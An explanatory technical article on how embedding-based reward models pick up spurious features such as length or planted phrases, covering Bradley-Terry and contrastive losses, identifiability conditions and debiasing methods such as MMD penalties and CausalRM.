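# Spurious Features in Embedding-Based Reward Models and How to Detect Them

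## What an embedding-based reward model is

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a piece of behavior, such as a chatbot's answer, a generated image or the path a robot takes across a room. Developers use one when nobody can write down a formula for good behavior but people can say which of two attempts they prefer. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's choices between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. That last stage uses the score in place of human judgment, so if the score tracks something people did not care about, the language model will tend to produce more of it.

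Most reward models compute the score in two steps. An encoder, written φ, turns the prompt x and the response y into an embedding, a vector that often holds a few thousand numbers. A reward head then turns the embedding into a single number. In the simplest case the head is linear:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here w is a vector with one weight for each number in the embedding, and the dot product multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the response's embedding lies along it. A property of the response can affect the score only if φ preserves some information about it and w gives that information nonzero weight.

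### Two training losses

Annotators usually supply choices, while the model has to supply scores. The standard bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from the assumption that every response has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers the first of two responses with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score turns this into a logistic function of the difference between the scores. The training loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is then

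L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If a model scores both responses equally, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores three points higher, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. Both values depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

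With a linear head, the preferred response's lead over the rejected one equals w · (φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)). Each training step on a pair therefore moves w along the difference between the two embeddings, and moves it further when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. Any feature that consistently differs between preferred and rejected responses will affect w, regardless of why it differs.

A contrastive loss works on the embeddings themselves. It needs an anchor a, a "positive" partner p that ought to resemble it and a "negative" partner n that ought not to. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, use a basic form, which as a quantity to minimize reads

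L = −log σ( f(a, p) ) − log( 1 − σ( f(a, n) ) )

where f is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The first term shrinks as the anchor and its positive partner come to point the same way, and the second shrinks as the anchor and the negative turn apart. Nothing in the formula mentions a score or a preference. People's preferences come in only through the choice of which examples count as positive and which as negative.

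Lambert also calls the Bradley-Terry loss contrastive, because it depends on the difference between two scores. But that loss constrains the embeddings only along w, whereas the loss on a, p and n arranges the whole embedding space.

### Causal features, spurious features and shortcuts

Suppose annotators compare answers to medical questions and always choose the correct one. Writers who knew the answer also tended to explain more, so the chosen answers are longer on average. Correctness is a causal feature because it makes an answer better by the annotators' standard. Length correlates with their choices in this dataset, but it is a spurious feature because making a wrong answer longer would not improve it.

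A toy embedding with only two numbers shows why this matters for training. Let the first number be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the second be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. In every training pair the annotators preferred a long correct answer, (1, 1), to a short wrong one, (0, 0). Three different heads fit these pairs equally well:

| Weights w (correctness, length) | Lead of the preferred answer in training | Lead of a short correct answer over a long wrong one |
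|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |

All three have the same Bradley-Terry loss, 0.13 per pair. They differ only on a kind of comparison that the training data did not contain.

The head with weights (0, 2) has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the researchers controlled for position, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like. Their example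 from photographs is an image classifier that has learned to look for grass and therefore misses a cow on a beach. In both cases, a test set drawn from the same source as the training set would not have revealed the shortcut.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) formally define spuriousness in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They fix a list of measurable features and an audit distribution, meaning a set of prompts and responses on which to test the model. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are held constant. Length can count as relevant under this definition where it still correlates with true quality, for instance because a longer answer may cover more of the question.

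Whether a feature is spurious also depends on what the reward model is meant to judge. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats a response's length in characters and its number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers as biases. That is plainly right for a reward model meant to judge factual accuracy, but paragraph breaks may be relevant to one that judges readability.

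### Four designs and their weak points

A spurious feature can get into a reward model through the pretrained encoder, the preference data, the pairs chosen for a contrastive loss, or the head. The model's design determines which of these matter most.

**A language model trained end to end.** According to Lambert, the most common reward model is a language model with a small linear layer added on top. The layer takes the model's internal state at the last token of the response and returns one number. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts the layer and the language model together, usually in a single pass through the data to limit overfitting. If preferred responses in the data happen to be longer, the layer's weights w may come to favor length, and the embedding φ may change so that length is easier to detect.

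The encoder also brings in tendencies of its own. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, on the same preference pairs with the same settings. They then had both models score single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma-based model did, and words about love and community lower. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. Runs with about 100,000 pairs or more reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, though a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that size. A preference for "freedom" over "love" is a different kind of bias from a preference for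 bold text, but the annotators' choices cannot explain it, because both models were trained on the same ones.

In one design, developers run each response through a language model once, store the embedding, and train only a small network, called a head, on these frozen embeddings. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical head with three layers and fewer than 600,000 parameters. Training it on 10,000 samples took 28 seconds on a CPU, while training a two-billion-parameter language model took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. The paper compares the two using labels from stronger reward models instead of human annotators, with controlled amounts of error added. The small heads matched or beat the larger model when labels were scarce or very noisy, but fell behind it on judgments of helpfulness as labels became cleaner and more plentiful.

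Freezing the encoder stops the preference data from changing φ, so any trace of length in the embedding was there beforehand. Training still determines how the head weights the embedding's properties, but the head can use only those that are already easy to read from the embedding. If length is easy to read and correctness is not, the head may well rely on length. Generating synthetic pairs from embeddings could also repeat a length bias in the preference data many times. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, start from 1,000 preference pairs and create more by adding small random changes to a compressed form of the embeddings. They prove that the new pairs approximately keep the original order of preference. If the preferred answers in the original pairs were longer, the synthetic pairs presumably carry the same bias.

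A frozen language model may already have been trained on preferences. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first adapt a Qwen3 language model on 95,017 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then freeze it and fit five linear probes, which are small linear readouts, to internal states from six of its layers. Each probe predicts a score from 1 to 5 for one quality: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage or fidelity to context. The reward is the average of the five scores. Two other language models supplied the target scores, so their biases are another possible source of spurious features.

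Splitting the reward into named parts makes it easier to inspect, but the parts overlap. When Wang and colleagues degraded the clarity of 200 responses, the clarity score fell by 0.93 on average and the compliance score by 0.86. Some of the drop in compliance may be justified, since an unclear answer can break an instruction about format. But the overlap means a head's label is weak evidence of what changes its score.

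**Preference embeddings.** Giving each response a single score forces preferences into one ranking, but people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, therefore represent each response as a vector and compute scores only for pairs. With two-dimensional vectors (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the score for preferring the first response is a₁b₂ − b₁a₂. Swapping the responses flips the sign. If every b is the same constant, the score reduces to a difference between two rewards, as in Bradley-Terry. Three vectors of length one, spaced equally around a circle, produce a cycle in which each response beats the next with a score of 0.87, or a probability of about 0.70. On four datasets built to contain such cycles, Zhang and colleagues' model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50 and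 63 percent correctly. The test pairs were new but came from the same datasets as the training pairs.

The added freedom applies to spurious features too. In this design, the effect of a longer answer depends on the answer it is compared with, so extra length can help in one comparison and hurt in another. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to watch length. They trained language models against both kinds of reward model, in four settings with three rounds each. After the last round, the models trained with preference embeddings won more often against a reference model than the others did in all four settings. They also wrote longer responses in all four, by 17 to 65 percent, and after a correction for length they won less often than the others. This does not prove that the preference embeddings favored length, since responses can grow for other reasons.

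**Similarity to a goal.** The last design doesn't need a trained head. It scores a behavior by the cosine similarity between its embedding and a goal vector g, in a space shaped by a contrastive loss. Nath and colleagues take g to be the average embedding of preferred responses and use this similarity alongside an ordinary reward head. Image-based rewards often take g from a text prompt, using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Most of the risk of learning a spurious feature now comes from the choice of positive and negative pairs. If the positives share a level of brightness that the negatives lack, the loss can group them by brightness. The goal vector can add to this risk, because if the preferred responses happen to be long, their average will be closer to the embeddings of long responses.

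### Encoding a feature and relying on it

An embedding encodes a feature if the feature can be read from it. The reward relies on the feature if changing the feature changes the score. The reward can rely only on features that the embedding encodes, but it can rely on an encoded feature to any degree, including not at all. In the toy example, all three heads share an embedding that encodes length perfectly, but length has no effect on the score from the head with weights (2, 0). More generally, if lengthening a response shifts its embedding by a vector δ, the score from a linear head with weights w changes by w · δ, which is zero when δ is perpendicular to w.

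This distinction was drawn before it was applied to reward models. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) separated the influence of information on a language model's behavior from the ability to extract it, and cited earlier work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model's task did not require. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) connects the distinction to the difference between observing and intervening. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activity whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer represents or computes refusal. To establish what changes the behavior, researchers have to alter the activity and observe the output. Some researchers reserve "encode" for information that the model uses, while others apply it to any information that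 can be decoded, which is the weaker sense and the one that a probe's evidence supports.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far the features a probe detects can differ from those that drive a model's answers. They instructed a language model to answer factual questions deceptively and used a probe to read truthfulness from its internal state. They then broke that state into thousands of learned features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few active features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Across five repetitions, deleting 23 features that ranked high on both lists flipped about 10 percent of the answers. Deleting 23 that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and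 deleting random features flipped 1 percent. The features that only the probe favored therefore had some effect, but they were a poor guide to what drove the answer.

Reliance is easy to confuse with a statistical measure that is easier to compute. Lamparth and colleagues define "linear reliance" as the coefficients of the weighted sum of listed features that best reproduces the learned reward, on average over the audit distribution. These coefficients come from existing responses, without editing any of them. The coefficient on length describes how the score varies with length across those responses, and length may be standing in for something absent from the list. The coefficients also depend on the responses as well as the reward model, so the same model can show no linear reliance on length in one collection of answers and a good deal in another.

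## What preference comparisons can and cannot identify

A preference label records which of two responses an annotator chose, but not why. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents the possible reasons in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In this graph, a prompt and its response contain both causal and spurious factors. Both kinds affect an ordinary reward model's score, although only the causal factors should. Crome, a method that trains reward models on edited responses, starts from a similar graph.

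The two groups can be correlated for several reasons. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) mentions a shared cause and biases in data collection. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add a direct causal arrow from the spurious factor to the annotator's choice, because people sometimes reward length or flattery for its own sake. The reason for the correlation affects how much additional data can help. If annotators care only about correctness, and long answers happen to be correct more often, then comparing a short correct answer with a long wrong one will reveal their standard. If they like length itself, further comparisons will only measure that preference more precisely, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward length too.

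### Two features that move together

The two numbers in the toy embedding now stand for quality and length and can take any value. The linear head gives them weights w_q and w_l. In every training pair, the better answer is 1 higher in both quality and length, so its score is higher by w_q + w_l. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when σ(w_q + w_l) equals the rate at which annotators pick the better answer. If that rate is 88 percent, the sum must be about 2, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88. Any weights with that sum fit equally well, including the three heads from the earlier table and (5, −3), and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

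Training still arrives at one of these solutions. If both weights start at zero, each gradient step changes them by the same amount, so they end at (1, 1). This is also the solution with the smallest norm, since its squared weights sum to 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0). Suppose the better answer in a new pair is higher in quality by 1 but shorter by 3. The score difference between it and the other answer is 1 − 3 = −2, so the model gives a probability of σ(−2) = 0.12 that it is preferred. A head with weights (2, 0) would give 0.88.

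The even split depends on the scale at which the embedding represents each feature. Suppose the encoder represents length twice as strongly, so that the difference in each training pair is (1, 2). The smallest weights that fit are then (0.4, 0.8). Length now supplies 1.6 of the 2 points, and the model gives the better answer in the new pair a probability of about 0.01. In a real embedding, these scales are a by-product of pretraining and fine-tuning, and contrastive training can skew them further by suppressing one of two equally useful features.

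A few disagreeing pairs can, in principle, separate the two weights. Suppose we add pairs in which the better answer is shorter by 1, so that its lead is w_q − w_l. If annotators still choose it 88 percent of the time, this difference must also be 2, and the only solution is (2, 0). With unlimited data, any share of such pairs would be enough.

With limited data, the share of pairs that disagree matters a great deal. If 10 pairs out of 1,000 disagree, the estimate of w_q − w_l depends on ten choices. If annotators pick the better answer in eight of them, the best fit is roughly (1.7, 0.3), and the better answer in the new pair gets a probability of 0.68. If they pick it in only seven, the fit is roughly (1.4, 0.6), the probability is 0.42, and the model again prefers the worse answer. Annotators who are right 88 percent of the time will get seven or fewer right in about one of every nine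 such sets of ten. Training may also stop too early, because once the weights reach (1, 1), the 990 agreeing pairs contribute no net gradient and only the other ten can separate the weights.

Preference comparisons also leave the rewards learned by language models partly undetermined. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Models that started from different pretraining runs agreed less than models that shared one. This fits the finding by Christian and colleagues that a base model's tendencies survive reward training, so pretraining partly determines what the annotations leave open. But disagreement can only reveal errors that differ between models, so it would miss a preference for long answers that all 25 shared to the same degree.

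### Conditions for identifying a reward

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, take their conditions from causal inference. They treat the prompt and two responses as a treatment that an annotator receives, and the annotator's choice as the outcome. A reward model has to predict the outcome of treatments that nobody received, and three assumptions together make that possible. Consistency means the recorded choice is the one the annotator would make when shown those texts. Unconfoundedness means nothing unrecorded affects both which texts an annotator sees and what they prefer. Positivity means every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

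Positivity is practically impossible to satisfy for text because almost every response is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker condition on latent features, the underlying properties on which the reward depends. If a set of latent features fully determines the reward, and every combination of those features can occur, then the preference for an unseen pair equals the average preference over observed pairs with the same features. In the two-weight example, high quality never occurs without greater length, so this condition is violated.

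Even when every condition holds, comparisons identify rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ from one prompt to the next. So if an answer to an algebra question scores higher than an answer to a cooking question, that does not show that people would prefer the algebra answer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured what happens when the condition on latent features nearly fails. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated from 0 to 5 on truthfulness and instruction following. They generated preference labels from an artificial reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters. They trained the reward models on the texts and labels but not the ratings. The correlation between the two ratings varied across the training sets but was always negative in the harder test set.

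| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs (%) | Accuracy under negative correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

An ordinary held-out test would have shown a loss of less than two points. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. The gap between the columns is already 4.8 points when the training correlation is zero, so some of it must come from the harder test pairs, but it grows to 9.8 points at a correlation of 0.9. Both features were legitimate parts of this reward, but the models got their relative weights wrong. This is the same statistical problem as with a spurious feature, though a milder mistake.

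Unconfoundedness fails easily when users write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, and they receive and prefer answers full of jargon. A model trained without information about who was asking may learn to favor jargon on those topics for everyone. To test a similar case, they used a public dataset in which some prompts are requests for help and others are attempts to provoke harmful behavior. In the original data, annotators judged answers to the requests for helpfulness and answers to the provocations for harmlessness. An augmented version has artificial labels for the opposite combinations.

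When the training data contained only the original combinations, all three model designs scored just under 55 percent on the opposite ones, even though each model received the annotator's objective as an input. Accuracy rose as the researchers added mixed examples. It rose further with a separate reward head for each objective, and further still when they also trained the shared embedding so that a second network could not predict the objective from it. These design changes helped most where confounding was strong, but they did not make up for the missing combinations.

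*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves a more optimistic result. For a neural head on a fixed embedding, the learned reward approaches the true one, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. This doesn't conflict with the two-weight example, because the theorem bounds the average error over pairs drawn like the training pairs, and the rewards converge on "a large subset of the embedding space". In the example, the model learns the sum of the weights perfectly on such pairs and errs only where there were no training pairs.

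The theorem also assumes that annotators' individual biases cancel out on average. If annotators as a group favor longer answers, that bias becomes part of the "true" reward the model converges to. The guaranteed convergence rate is also slow. For an embedding with 2,000 dimensions and a moderately smooth reward, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−0.001), where n is the number of comparisons, so doubling the data lowers it by less than a tenth of a percent. Actual errors may fall much faster than the bound.

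### Penalizing dependence on a named feature

If the comparisons don't determine how much length should count, developers can specify it themselves. Wang and colleagues start from counterfactual invariance, the requirement that a response's score would stay the same if only its length, or another named feature, had been different. Checking this directly takes pairs of responses that differ only in that feature, which are hard to write. They therefore require the distribution of scores to be the same at every length, which follows from counterfactual invariance under their causal graph.

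The method sorts responses into bins by the spurious feature and adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss, written L_pref:

L = L_pref + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and the sum runs over pairs of bins. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An unconditional version compares bins using all their responses, while a conditional version compares them separately for preferred and rejected responses.

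Matching distributions is necessary for invariance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but it isn't sufficient. A model could add a point for extra length on mathematics prompts and subtract one on casual conversation, and the two effects could cancel in every bin. The unconditional penalty can also remove a real difference in quality. If longer answers in the data are better on average, the model has to ignore that to give every bin the same score distribution.

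If every preferred answer in the two-weight example has length 1 and every rejected answer has length 0, the unconditional penalty pushes the scores of preferred and rejected answers together, which conflicts with the preference loss. The conditional penalty is zero whatever the weights, because length doesn't vary within either group. If we add a few short preferred answers of the same quality as the long ones, long and short preferred answers differ in score by w_l, and the conditional penalty pushes this difference toward zero. Since the formula gives each pair of bins equal weight, a small bin can count as much as a large one. The conditional penalty can thus strengthen weak evidence about length, but only if the data contain some such evidence.

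Wang and colleagues' test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, did contain such exceptions. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80 percent probability and to the rejected answer with 20 percent probability. They then trained a language model against each reward and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. All 50 responses contained the phrase for 93 percent of prompts under the standard reward, 63 percent with the unconditional penalty, and 20 percent with the conditional one. The language model had already learned to use the phrase in an earlier training stage, so these figures reflect how well each reward reversed existing behavior.

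The penalty had mixed effects on accuracy. In one test, the model had to classify reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept. For restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the conditional penalty cut the bias score from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71 to 99 percent. For film reviews that mentioned music, it cut the bias score from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74 to 56 percent. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on the film reviews to 88 percent but cut the bias score only to 9.5. A lower bias score alone doesn't show that the model has learned the right feature, since random guessing would also score low.

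### Recovering the factors behind the text

Instead of penalizing the score, a developer could try to isolate the non-spurious part of the text and train the reward on that part alone. In general, the data do not determine this split. Suppose that quality and length are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, each a mixture of quality and length, that are also independent and follow the same curve. A network that generates text from these mixtures can undo the rotation internally and produce exactly the same texts, so no amount of text can show which coordinates are the real ones.

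*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum et al., 2025) proves that a measured attribute can break this tie. The proof assumes that an invertible function generates each prompt and response from a set of latent variables, so the text fully determines the variables. The variables may influence one another. The developer also observes a surrogate m for the spurious attribute, such as response length or the presence of a phrase. The paper calls latent variables spurious if they depend statistically on m. The goal is to recover c, the largest set of latent variables independent of m.

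The main assumption is that m influences the spurious variables richly enough. Specifically, for any region of the latent space that has positive probability and whose boundary depends on the spurious variables, there must be two values of m under which the region has different probabilities. The theorem states that a model recovers c up to an invertible transformation if it reproduces the joint distribution of texts and m and its component ĉ is independent of m. This means ĉ contains the same information as c, possibly in different coordinates.

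The proof is by contradiction. Suppose ĉ depended on the spurious variables. Then for some range of values, ĉ would fall in that range exactly when the variables lie in a region whose boundary depends on the spurious ones. By the assumption, the probability of this region changes with m. But ĉ is independent of m, so its probability of falling in any range cannot change. Hence ĉ depends only on c, and because the whole mapping is invertible, ĉ keeps all the information in c. Two values of m are enough, whereas an earlier theorem of this type needed more than twice as many values as there are spurious variables.

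This result is limited because c is defined only by its independence from m, without reference to preferences. If better answers tend to be longer, quality depends statistically on length, so it counts as spurious and the method may discard it. In the two-weight example, c would contain neither feature. The theorem suits data in which the attribute varies for unrelated reasons, such as when a coin flip decides whether the writer should aim for a long answer.

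Ng and colleagues also treat the case without a surrogate, using several annotators. Each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the latent variables. If their weightings vary enough, the variables that all of them use are identifiable. For these to be exactly the legitimate variables, Ng and colleagues assume that every annotator uses all the legitimate variables and that no spurious variable influences every annotator. A mild taste for length shared by all annotators would violate the second assumption and make length indistinguishable from a causal feature. This version also requires a numerical reward for each annotator, which ordinary preference data do not supply. The experiments cover only the version with a surrogate.

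### From the theorem to a training method

To build a practical version, Ng and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses text into latent variables and reconstructs it from them. Its loss is

L = −E[ log p(T | ẑ) ] + β · KL( q(ẑ | T) ‖ p(ẑ | m) ) + λ · HSIC(ĉ, m)

T is the text and ẑ is the full set of learned variables, which includes ĉ. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL term penalizes the difference between the distribution of the variables inferred from a text and the distribution the model predicts for that text's value of m. The HSIC term penalizes statistical dependence between ĉ and m. The encoder builds on BERT and the decoder on GPT-2. A small network then learns a Bradley-Terry reward from ĉ alone.

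On artificial data that satisfied the theorem's assumptions, with 20,000 samples for each of two values of m, the learned and true variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. In a text experiment, Ng and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers, then weakened that association in a series of test sets. The reward trained on ĉ had a worst-case accuracy of 63 percent, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary head on BERT embeddings and 54 percent for Wang and colleagues' penalty. In a test with shoe reviews, where positive training reviews mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size, the corresponding figures were 60, 31 and 34 percent, in the same order.

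Random guessing scored 49 percent in both tests, so the method avoided the worst failures without becoming accurate. The experiments also violate the theorem's assumption that correctness is independent of the surrogate, because the planted phrase was correlated with correct answers in training. Still, separating the "clean" variables from the "spurious" ones seems to have helped. On the shoe reviews, a reward trained on the clean variables alone had a worst-case accuracy of 60 percent and an average bias of 0.15, compared with 55 percent and 0.42 for a reward trained on both.

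The other assumptions may also fail for real text. An exact inverse requires every latent variable to be recoverable from each text, but a short answer may be compatible with several levels of knowledge or care on the writer's part. The developer must also choose m in advance, so a reward with no spurious dependence on length can still rely on bold text if nobody measured it.

### CausalRM and its factored embedding

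Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming the spurious feature. Their model, CausalRM, takes the embedding h from a language model and maps it to two smaller vectors: c, with 128 numbers, for causal factors, and s, with 512 numbers, for the rest. A linear reward head reads only c. In simplified notation, the loss is

L = L_pref + λ₁ · KL(c) + λ₂ · KL(s) + λ₃ · ‖h − ĥ‖² − λ₄ · L_adv

L_pref is again the Bradley-Terry loss. The two KL terms pull the distributions of c and s toward a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information each can carry. The squared distance between h and ĥ, the reconstruction of h from c and s together, is minimized so that the pair keeps most of the information in the embedding. L_adv is the error of an adversary, a second linear head that learns to predict preferences from s. The adversary is trained to lower this error and the encoder to raise it,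 which removes preference-related information from s.

None of these terms marks length as spurious. If length predicts the annotators' choices, L_pref pushes the encoder to put length in c, and the adversary pushes it to remove length from s. In the two-weight example, CausalRM's objective would therefore not favor quality over length. Whether CausalRM does better on real data, where the correlation is imperfect, is an empirical question.

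Yang and colleagues tested sensitivity to length on preferred solutions to mathematics problems. They grouped the solutions by length, averaged the normalized reward in each group, and took the standard deviation of the averages. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.09 for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, a method with separate heads for quality and length, even though the last two explicitly target length. The standard model tended to give longer solutions lower scores. Using only preferred solutions keeps correctness roughly constant. But Yang and colleagues did not change the length of any solution, so the effect of length may still be mixed with that of problem difficulty.

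The sycophancy test added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to responses in a dialogue dataset, with a probability of 0.8 for preferred responses and 0.2 for rejected ones. A rule that picks the response with the prefix, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right on 80 percent of such pairs. The standard model, trained and tested on the unaltered data, was right on 70.6 percent, so the shortcut predicted the labels better than the content did. In the altered test sets, the prefix appeared at a rate of 0.3 on both preferred and rejected responses.

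| Reward model | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2 | −11.4 | 53.9 | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2 | −8.9 | 56.9 | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8 | −4.0 | 57.3 | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.6 | −1.7 | 61.2 | −1.1 |

The changes are relative to the same design trained and tested without the planted prefix. In this test, the contrastive loss in GoalRM, Nath and colleagues' model, reduced the damage from the shortcut but left most of it. InfoRM compresses the embedding into a single small vector without dividing it. The penalty on a named feature, applied here to the prefix, reached 67.1 percent in distribution and 57.9 percent out of distribution.

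The standard model's loss is about as large as it would be if the model relied completely on the prefix. If the test prefixes were placed independently, exactly one response had the prefix in 42 percent of pairs. A model that followed the prefix in those pairs, and judged the others as well as before, would be right about 62 percent of the time. But the planted phrase is a stock opening that doesn't agree with anything the user believes. The test therefore measures reliance on a few fixed words, which may be easier to remove than reliance on agreement expressed in many different ways.

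Much of the protection seems to come from compression. InfoRM alone accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the standard model's in-distribution loss and CausalRM's. Removing the adversary from CausalRM lowered in-distribution accuracy on the altered data by 3.3 points, while removing the KL term on s lowered it by 6.7 and removing both KL terms lowered it by 24.6. These results are evidence that the full design trains a more robust model, but weaker evidence that c holds the causal factors and s the spurious ones.

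Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in correct mathematics solutions with a wrong one, changing nothing else. CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1 percent of cases, compared with 65.0 percent for the standard model. When they put the right answer into wrong solutions, the reward rose in 86.6 percent of cases for CausalRM and 63.7 percent for the standard model. Since only the answer changed, the test shows that CausalRM responds more consistently to the final answer, which should affect the reward. However, the corrected solutions still contained faulty working, so a reward meant to measure reasoning should perhaps not have risen so reliably.

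Yang and colleagues also prove that the causal factors are identifiable, under assumptions close to those of Ng and colleagues. The data must come from several environments that differ only in their spurious factors, and the learned causal factors, c, must have the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM's loss contains no environment label, so it does not enforce this match between distributions. A training set that met the data requirement might combine answers from one source where better answers tend to be longer with answers from another where they tend to be shorter.

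## Shortcuts in contrastive learning

The two-weight example showed how a reward head would divide its weight between quality and length, given a fixed embedding. Contrastive training shapes the embedding itself and can drop one of two useful features before any reward head is trained. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on image encoders between 2020 and 2024. Images suit this research because an experimenter can paste a second feature onto a picture and control how easy that feature is to detect.

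### How InfoNCE works

InfoNCE is a widely used contrastive loss that turns training into a multiple-choice question: which of several candidates comes from the same source as the anchor? SimCLR, a standard method for images, makes two random variations of each picture by cropping it and shifting its colors. One variation is the anchor x and the other is its positive x⁺. Variations of other pictures are the negatives. The encoder f maps each one to a vector of length one, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. The loss for one anchor is

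L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ e^(sᵢ⁻/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the anchor's similarity to its positive, sᵢ⁻ is its similarity to the i-th negative, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right candidate. With a single negative it equals σ((s⁺ − s⁻)/τ), so InfoNCE becomes the Bradley-Terry loss, with similarity to the anchor (divided by τ) in place of the reward.

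Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.9 and two negatives have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the model gives the positive a probability of 0.61 and the loss is 0.50. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. A low temperature also concentrates training on the negatives that most resemble the anchor. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its term in the sum, so the closer negative gets about twice the push of the farther one at a temperature of 0.5 and 55 times the push at 0.1.

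A feature helps with this task only if the anchor and the positive share it and at least some negatives lack it. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colors, so an encoder could match them by color and learn nothing about the object. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* that SimCLR's embeddings are much worse without its random color shifts, which make color an unreliable clue. Choosing negatives that share the anchor's color has a similar effect, since redness can't identify the positive if every picture in the batch is red.

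### Why a low loss can leave features out

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) study feature suppression, in which an encoder uses some of the features that distinguish its examples and ignores others. They define a feature as suppressed if the distribution of the encoder's embeddings is the same for every value of the feature. They prove that an encoder can suppress a feature and still reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss.

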